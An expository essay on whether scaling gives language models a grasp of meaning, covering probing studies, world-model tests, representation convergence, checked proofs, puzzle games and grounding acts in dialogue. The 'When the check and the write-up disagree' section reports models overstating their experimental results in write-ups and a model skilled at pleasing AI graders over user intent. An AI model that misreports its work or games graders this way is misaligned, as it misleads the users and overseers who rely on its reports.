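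In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the clearest comparison of model sizes, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Meta's base Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to estimate latitude and longitude. They did the same with smaller regions and with dates. The table gives R² on names the probes had not seen in training.

| What the probe estimates | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
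|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores rise with size in every row, though even the smallest model has a good map of the world. They rise most where the smallest model does badly, as with individual schools and churches in New York, which matches the pattern of factual recall in *Predictable Confabulations*. Part of the improvement may come from the probes, since the largest model's vectors are twice as long as the smallest's and give a probe twice as many weights to fit. Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was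 trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

The researchers tested whether the models stored only countries, like the model in the three-number example, by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training and then testing the probe on places there. They scored each estimate by the share of other places whose estimates landed closer to the true location, so a perfect score is 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the country worsened the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. So the model stores some geography beyond country names, but the probe supplies part of the conversion into latitude and longitude.

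On this harder test, larger models had almost no advantage. The scores for omitted countries were 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 in order of size. The improvement in the table may therefore come mostly from larger models placing particular towns and landmarks more accurately on a layout that the smallest model already has.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that respond to dates. In the smallest Llama-2, they set the value of one such neuron while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value could change the predicted decade for all three, so the model does use some of its information about dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later fitted curves and curved surfaces to Llama-2's internal states, using the same data, and found that these also follow time and place. A straight direction may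 therefore only approximate how the model stores a date.

### A good map and bad routes

A model can perform well and still seem to lack a coherent picture of its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each given as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The best network, trained on random routes, proposed legal turns about 99 percent of the time.

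They then reconstructed the street map that the network's routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets running in physically impossible directions. Adding random errors to routes from the true map did not account for this. When the researchers forced the taxi off its preferred course three quarters of the time, the routes got much worse. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

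Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal states and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. From those states, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. To test whether the network uses this information, they "teleported" the taxi before a move by subtracting the vector for its actual intersection and adding the vector for another one next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 percent of cases when they used random intersections.

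The network produces bad routes because it sometimes loses track of its location. It represents 4,516 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Training rides began about 9 moves from the destination, but test rides were typically at least 32 moves long. When the network is still far from the destination after many moves, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network then proposes a turn that is legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

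So the routes were poor evidence about the model's internal map, but Vafa and colleagues were right that a passenger couldn't count on accurate directions. A model with an accurate map can still give wrong directions if it has the wrong position. In the repaired rides, a person supplied the correct position, but a deployed system would have to find it on its own.

In a small test of scale, Beckmann and colleagues compared two of the same networks, one with vectors of 1,600 numbers and the other with vectors of 384. Both had 48 layers and were trained on rides that wandered at random. Their maps were about equally good, and 96.7 percent of the smaller network's rides were legal, compared with 91.5 percent of the larger network's. The choice of training rides had a far larger effect. A network of the larger size trained on slightly varied shortest routes encoded only 17 percent of intersections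 reliably. Shortest routes rarely pass through most intersections from every direction, so they contain less information about how the streets connect.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A second failure has not been overcome in this way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them accurately. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

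Their method examines how a model extrapolates from a little new information. If its internal states are organized around Newtonian mechanics, a few examples of forces should be enough for it to predict others in line with the law. The model they tested did not do this. When they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law that changed with the task.

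Predicting an orbit does not require Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler described the shapes and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a model can likewise extend a curve without representing what causes it. The result is therefore a reason not to infer a deep model of the world from accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which are trained on physics textbooks as well as tables of positions.

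Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. According to Beckmann and colleagues, this work found that sequence models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. The taxi network does this too, but it also distinguishes the individual intersections. The grouping helps it because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm. A model that groups states this way may therefore still have a more detailed record of them.

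### A circuit that links words to surroundings

Maps and boards record a situation, but Harnad asked how a particular word becomes connected to a particular thing. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this question with a small experiment in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They trained networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different to the network as "book" and "horse".

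The test compares two contexts. In the match condition, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". In the mismatch condition, the note mentions a toy instead. The researchers measure how much more probable the match makes the spoken word "book":

gain = log P(book | match) − log P(book | mismatch)

For example, if the probability is 0.20 with the matching note and 0.05 with the other, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Averaged over 100 nouns, the gain grew steadily during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At first, the gain was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other, but how often they did so explained less of the gain as training went on. LSTMs, an older type of network, showed little gain.

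Wu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between token positions. Some heads in the middle layers carry information from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, switching these heads off raised the average loss on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves that word's typical probability. Switching off the same number of random heads did not. The researchers found the same kind of circuit when they replaced the notes with photographs, though the gain was smaller.

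With written notes, the circuit links one symbol to another, which Harnad's dictionary learner could also do. The photographs are stronger evidence of grounding, since the network has to connect "horse" to part of a picture. But these networks had only 4 to 18 layers, and the study did not test whether the link improves with size. The study does show that a model can learn such a link just by predicting words, and that the link contributes to its predictions.

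### From one language to another

If larger models have more abstract internal states, these should depend less on the words that express an idea. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's internal states into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing, and followed how the features influence each other. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.

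They also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The conceptual role view predicts this, although two models are too few to establish a trend and may differ in more than size. A model that shares features between "small" and "petit" has found what the two words have in common, but that is still a relation between words.

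### Do text and image models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that scale drives this convergence. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall. If the hypothesis is right, a large enough text model would represent the world in much the same way as a model trained only on pictures.

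Huh and colleagues compared language models with an image model using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest vectors in the image model and the ten captions closest to its own in a language model. The score is the share of items on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, up to 0.16. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a poor match with large differences left to explain.

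They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a network learns vectors whose similarity reflects how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If rain and umbrellas each appear 10 percent of the time, and appear together 5 percent of the time, the value is the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.01, or 1.61. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, this value would be the same for pictures as for sentences, so networks of this kind would learn the same similarities from either.

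Real captions don't meet that condition because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", also have no corresponding picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge both problems and expect missing information to limit the match. They also suggest that if scale brings models closer to reality, larger models should make fewer false statements, provided the training data are good enough. *AA-Omniscience* found no consistent fall in hallucination rates with size, which counts against that implication.

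Several tests in 2026 weakened the original evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the length of a network's vectors and with its number of layers. The number of layers matters because researchers choose the best match among pairs of layers, and more layers give them more pairs. After they corrected for the scores that mismatched data would produce, most of the evidence for convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

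Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement between image and language models about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a larger collection, an image model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Two image models, or two language models, still scored 0.35 or higher in large collections.

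When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten, the match between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million, stronger language models had an advantage when the nearest 1 percent were counted, but not when only the nearest ten were. So stronger models agree better with image models about broad categories, but not about finer distinctions. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among the 55 language models they tested, recent ones no longer followed the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

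Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of that levelling-off to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. With careful descriptions written by people, a language model's match with an image model had a correlation of 0.66 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after another model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The match did not correlate significantly with scores in mathematics, which depend less on how things look. These results restore the trend for newer models, but only for the coarse kind of agreement, because Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

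Researchers still dispute how much agreement there is beyond that. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 17 image models and found convergence in neighbours and in the shortest set of links connecting all the items, a property of the whole collection. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that, for one corrected measure of overall arrangement, the trend with language-model size depends on how researchers prepare the data, and it treats the question as open.

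Size may not be the main cause of the match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text network with 109 million parameters, trained on text that accompanies 940 million web images. It was trained to predict internal vectors instead of the next token. Its match with an image model scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, the best language model in the comparison, which is about 660 times larger. Text written to go with pictures is mostly about visible things, which probably helps. Enlarging an ordinary language model may therefore improve its match with images, but it's an inefficient way to do so.

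### Smells, textures and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words. Some ratings covered properties such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, while others covered how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university that led the study.

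The models came closest to people on properties unrelated to the senses, did worse on sensory ones, and worst on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on properties related to vision. These results support Harnad's emphasis on the senses, and Piantadosi and Hill expected this kind of gap.

These answers are only indirect evidence of what the models store. A model might hold information about how people kick a ball and fail to use it when asked for a number between 0 and 5. Commercial models also differ in size and post-training, which weakens the comparison between models with and without image training. Still, the pattern fits the results on colours and maps. People write down distances, borders and directions, so text contains detailed information about where cities are. They seldom describe which muscles they use to lift a cup, and more text of the same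 kind would add little about it.

### A map of what?

Beckmann and colleagues point out that their taxi network meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. Its internal states have the same structure as the streets, and the network uses that structure to choose its moves. But both conditions would hold equally well for another city with an identical street plan. The structure alone doesn't make it a map of Manhattan, which is the permutation objection applied to a real network. To say which city it represents, we have to refer to something outside the network, such as that the rides came from Manhattan.

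The probes on Llama-2 themselves link the model's internal states to real places. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of a probe's training data, the probe could still use those states to place it in roughly the right direction from its neighbours, but it needed labelled places to find the country's actual latitude. The labels connected an arrangement that the model already largely contained to actual locations on the globe. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a large model needs few such labels, so scale would be valuable even if it never supplied the link itself.

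*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the convergence studies. Two networks can have similar states that don't represent the same thing, or anything at all, unless something determines what the states represent. The paper recommends studying how a state functions in the whole system, which interventions partly do. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, its moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence of representation than a similarity score.

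For a state to represent something, Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that training kept it because of the information it carries. The Llama-2 results count against the idea that meeting this condition requires training on ratings or answer keys, because base models already have states that vary with real latitudes. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that pretraining kept those states because they help predict text about places, not because they track the places themselves. Probes could help decide between these explanations only on pairs like Rome and New York, where popular belief about which city is farther north is wrong.

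## Do gains in capability show a grasp of meaning?

Researchers who studied the taxi network disagreed about whether it had learned a coherent map of Manhattan, although the turns it proposed were nearly always legal. What a model can do is therefore a separate question from what it stores. The evidence about what models can do became much stronger in 2026, when they proved theorems that had been open for decades, wrote complicated software and won games whose rules they had not been told. Many people conclude that such models must grasp at least part of what their symbols mean, but sceptics reject that conclusion while accepting the results.

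### The argument from capability

A confident, well-written answer can win over a reader and still be wrong. Good writing makes no difference to a computer that runs a program, checks a proof or keeps score in a game. Someone who takes the gains to be real can argue as follows:

- Models pass checks that persuasive wording cannot influence.
- They pass them on problems whose solutions were not in their training data, so they are not just recalling answers.
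- The best explanation is that they keep track of what the symbols stand for, such as the value of a variable or the position of a piece.
- Keeping track of this, and acting on it, is at least part of grasping meaning.
- Larger models pass more of these checks, so scale brings a better grasp.

It is possible to accept that a model grasps what a variable stands for and still doubt that its size is the reason.

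### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, shows how little appearances count. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

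`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will compile, however plausible the proof looks. Anthropic has since produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of the real theorem. The post's author would not vouch for it until they had compiled it, which required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

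On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45 percent came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign in a well-written paper, but a proof that depends on one does not compile in Lean.

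TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Luck is a poor explanation for hundreds of results. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a system gets each step right with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. It would complete the proof with a probability of 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so 4,000 attempts would probably produce no proofs. To succeed 9 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right with a probability of about 0.988. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real models revise their drafts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

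Specialists in formal proof broadly accept that AI can prove theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against rushing to formalize everything, but write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose.

A computer-checked proof can prove the wrong statement. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

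A correct proof gives some indirect evidence that the statement is the intended one. The research group Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its long proof. The statement relies on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This makes sense because a slip usually makes a theorem false, as the zero does in the Fermat example, and a false statement has no proof. However, a slip can also make a statement trivially true, for instance by limiting it to numbers that are both above and below 3, which don't exist, so a person still has to compare the code with what mathematicians mean.

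### What a program returns

Bender and Koller's Java test asked a model that had seen only code to give a program's output. In *CRUXEval* (2024), Gu and colleagues set a similar task for ordinary models, using 800 short Python functions that another model had written. The following function is simpler than most of those in the test, but works in the same way:

```
def f(s):
    t = ""
    for c in s:
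        if c not in t:
            t = c + t
    return t
```

Given "banana", the function f returns "nab". It goes through the letters and adds each one to the front of t unless t already contains it, so t is first "b", then "ab", then "nab", and the remaining letters change nothing. If the fifth line were `t = t + c`, the function would return "ban". The two versions look almost the same, and the name f doesn't describe what the function does, so a model needs to follow the steps to answer reliably.

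GPT-4 gave the right output 81 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The test also allows a fairly clean comparison of model sizes, because Meta trained its Code Llama models in much the same way. Without written reasoning, their scores rose from about 34 percent with 7 billion parameters to about 42 percent with 34 billion. But StarCoder2, a model from another group with only 15 billion parameters, scored about 47 percent, so better training helped more than greater size.

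None of these models took the Java test in its original form, but 81 percent is hard to explain by surface resemblance alone.

Newer systems do much more than predict single outputs. In a lecture in March 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests. The AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input. One natural requirement for a compression program is

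unpack(pack(x)) = x for every file x

A program could in principle pass a test suite that tries a million files by treating those files as special cases, but a proof rules that out.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison that November. Because a change must both work and suit what the maintainers want, the test provides some evidence about a model's grasp of communicative intent as well as its programming ability. However, grading it involves more judgment than checking whether code compiles.

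### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games played on a grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under 1 percent when the nonprofit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on an adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

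The model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier versions of the test, explains that the organizers publish top scores only for hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that models have already seen them. The model is also unlikely to have found the solutions by random trial and error, since an earlier version of it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

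The same analysis found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the direction a hub was pointing and the length of some mechanisms. This looks like referential grounding on a very small scale, because "hub" stands for something in the game and a plan based on the wrong direction should fail. Researchers could test whether the model relies on its notes by changing one and checking whether its next moves change to match, as they did with Othello-GPT's record of the board.

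The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and says its symbolic models vindicate his argument. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects the system to perform best where answers can be verified.

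The scores also depend heavily on what the system carries over from one move to the next. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7 percent on the standard setup at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

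So the earlier low scores were weak evidence that models could not understand the games, because a person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also do badly. The rise from under 1 percent to 100 percent also overstates how much the models improved, since part of it came from the software around them.

### How much of this is size?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, not size alone. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, including attempts at the checked tasks that Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding favours. Many of the year's results also depended on tools or on large numbers of agents working together. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with a model from 2024 therefore can't separate the effect of scale from the effects of these other factors.

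A few comparisons hold at least the size of the model fixed. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a model that attempted a set of research problems in mathematics while it was still in training. It first solved two, and as training went on it solved at least three more, by the researchers' own estimate. More parameters cannot explain this gain, but more training computation can, and that is also a form of scale. Training may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry.

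A very small system can also do well. The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, uses still puzzles instead of games. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of GPT-2, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. The winning score in the previous year's competition was 24.03 percent, although that was on a different, private set of puzzles. The small model's developers trained it from scratch instead of starting from a language model, so it probably has little or no command of English. A system can evidently solve many of these puzzles without knowing what any word means, so high scores on them are limited evidence about its grasp of language.

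An older study shows how hard it is to infer the effect of size from commercial products. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) asked Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 whether sentences were grammatical, and used the number of parameters as the only predictor of performance. One sentence was "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", which sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. ChatGPT-4 was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people, but it did better than people only on the grammatical sentences. It also changed its answer more often than people did when asked again. The researchers thought it unlikely that scaling alone would remove such differences. But the three systems also differed in training, and two of them might have seen the test sentences, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

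### Defining a concept and using it

Many tests of capability are exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that such exams may not work for models. An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a concept. It is a good exam if anyone who answers those correctly would also answer the rest correctly. People usually would, because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can almost always recognize one.

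A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some other x

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. It then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

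"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example of it, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing.) They failed about 40 percent of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

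All seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so these rates probably overstate how often current models fail in this way. The study's evidence is mixed on whether better training solves the problem. In one check, each model judged its own examples, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted itself far less often than GPT-4o. In another, which started from correct answers to benchmark questions and then asked related questions, o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o.

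This problem affects some evidence much more than the rest. An exam answer might just repeat a definition, but a system that proves a new theorem about groups has to use the definition of a group correctly throughout the proof. A model could still use a concept well in proofs and badly elsewhere, and so lack part of what Marcus means by robustness.

### Numbers and dogs

Mathematics and code also differ from most of what people talk about. If someone swaps the words "two" and "three" and changes the meaning of "plus" and every other operation to match, all the theorems stay true. On a common view, nothing important has changed, because mathematics concerns only how its objects are related. If someone swaps "dog" and "cat" in the same way, every sentence can still be true, but a vet who reads notes written with the swapped words in the ordinary way will operate on the wrong animal.

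The permutation objection is therefore weak in mathematics, where getting all the relations right may be all there is to grasp. So checked proofs are good evidence for the conceptual role view in its most favourable case, but much weaker evidence that a model could connect "dog" with dogs. Programs fall between the two. A program's state is a physical state of a computer, but a model can follow it without a sensor because the code determines everything that happens.

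Some recent gains do involve physical objects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 percent on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20 percent. This result is more relevant to Harnad's horse example than a proof is, because a robot that misidentifies a cup will usually fail to pick it up. But Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with images or actions. The result therefore weakens the claim that today's AI products have no grasp of meaning, though it doesn't show whether more text alone would have been enough.

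### When the check and the write-up disagree

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, but they could run experiments, which cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

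Here the same system produced a result that others could measure and a text that made the result sound better than it was. Human researchers also exaggerate, and nobody infers that they don't understand their own experiments. The finding is a reason to rely on the measurements rather than the text, and to be careful about crediting models with similar ability in fields where there is nothing to measure.

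A model may also be able to solve hard problems without working out which problem the user wanted solved. OpenAI announced substantial improvements in how well GPT-6 Astra understands what users intend. Mowshowitz writes that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not this matches the user's intent. This is one commentator's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, but it fits the distinction between the two kinds of grounding. A system can produce a proof that a proof checker accepts without having to work out what somebody meant.

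### What could count against the sceptic?

A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that the models' usefulness was never in dispute, and that a pocket calculator is also useful without grasping meaning. Ray and Guest make a similar argument.

The reply that performance was never the issue is only partly right historically, because Bender and Koller did make predictions about performance when they discussed the bear and simple sums. Someone who gives this reply now has given up part of the original position.

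Some sceptics' remaining doubts can still be tested. Marcus questions whether a model's abilities are robust, so a model that still succeeded after unfamiliar changes to the task would count against his doubts. Bender and Koller's Java test could also be run more or less as they described it. Researchers would remove all tests, comments and sample outputs from a large collection of code, train a model on the rest, and ask it what new programs return. Correct answers would show, by Bender and Koller's own standard, that the model had learned some meaning from form alone. If larger and larger models trained this way kept failing, people who expect scale to supply meaning would have to explain why.

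Other sceptics say that no behaviour could show a grasp of meaning in a language model. This is a coherent position about what "meaning" should refer to. But it rules out a model's failures as evidence along with its successes, so someone who holds this view cannot point to invented references, bad rhymes or GPT-2's advice about bears to show that the model does not understand.

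## Do larger models check that they have understood their partner?

People's requests often leave something out, so the recipient has to guess or ask. Communicative grounding depends on such questions because partners need evidence that they have understood each other. If scaling improves grounding, larger models should seek that evidence when they need it and act on what they learn. So far there is little sign that they do, and how developers train a model seems to matter more than its size.

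### Three grounding acts

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three things that a listener can do to build common ground, which they call grounding acts:

- A clarification request checks the meaning of something already said. A student says she is a sort of president of her class, and the teacher asks whether she means a head girl.
- An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding and does nothing else.
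- A follow-up question asks for more, which implies that the listener has understood so far. Someone says their friends are upset that they are changing jobs, and the listener asks if they are happy about the new one.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model received the preceding conversation and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions.

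A model could ask as many questions as a person but at the wrong moments. The researchers therefore also measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the person and the model both use an act or both don't, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose that in 100 turns a person asks 28 follow-up questions and a model asks 11, with 5 on the same turns. They agree on those 5 turns and on the 66 where neither asks, so p_o is 0.71. p_e is 0.28 × 0.11 + 0.72 × 0.89, or about 0.67, so κ is only about 0.12.

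On average, GPT-3.5 used the three acts 77.5 percent less often than people did. In emotional support conversations, 27.9 percent of people's messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 10.8 percent of GPT-3.5's and 12.3 percent of GPT-4's. Agreement with people on when to ask a follow-up question, measured by κ (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4. Between two people, it was 0.36.

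These models are old, but comparing them suggests that training explains how often they asked questions. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5 but asked hardly any more questions. A version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29.4 percent of its messages, about as often as people did.

### What preference optimization does to questions

To test this, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages. Fine-tuning on example dialogues had no measurable effect on agreement with people. The second stage was direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The longer it went on, the lower κ fell for all three acts. The effect on how often the model used them was mixed:

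| Share of emotional-support messages with | People | Mistral after fine-tuning | Mistral after preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| a follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| an acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| a clarification request | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The total rose only because the model produced many more acknowledgements. In a second comparison, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters trained on human feedback, preference optimization reduced the acts overall, by 12.1 percent with the same method and 7.0 percent with another. Agreement fell in both comparisons, but the acts became less frequent only in the second.

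A model can acknowledge something without acting on it, so more acknowledgements are not much of a gain. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged users' corrections slightly more often than it revised its work to match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. The mismatch was clearest in coding, where an early wrong assumption becomes part of the program's structure.

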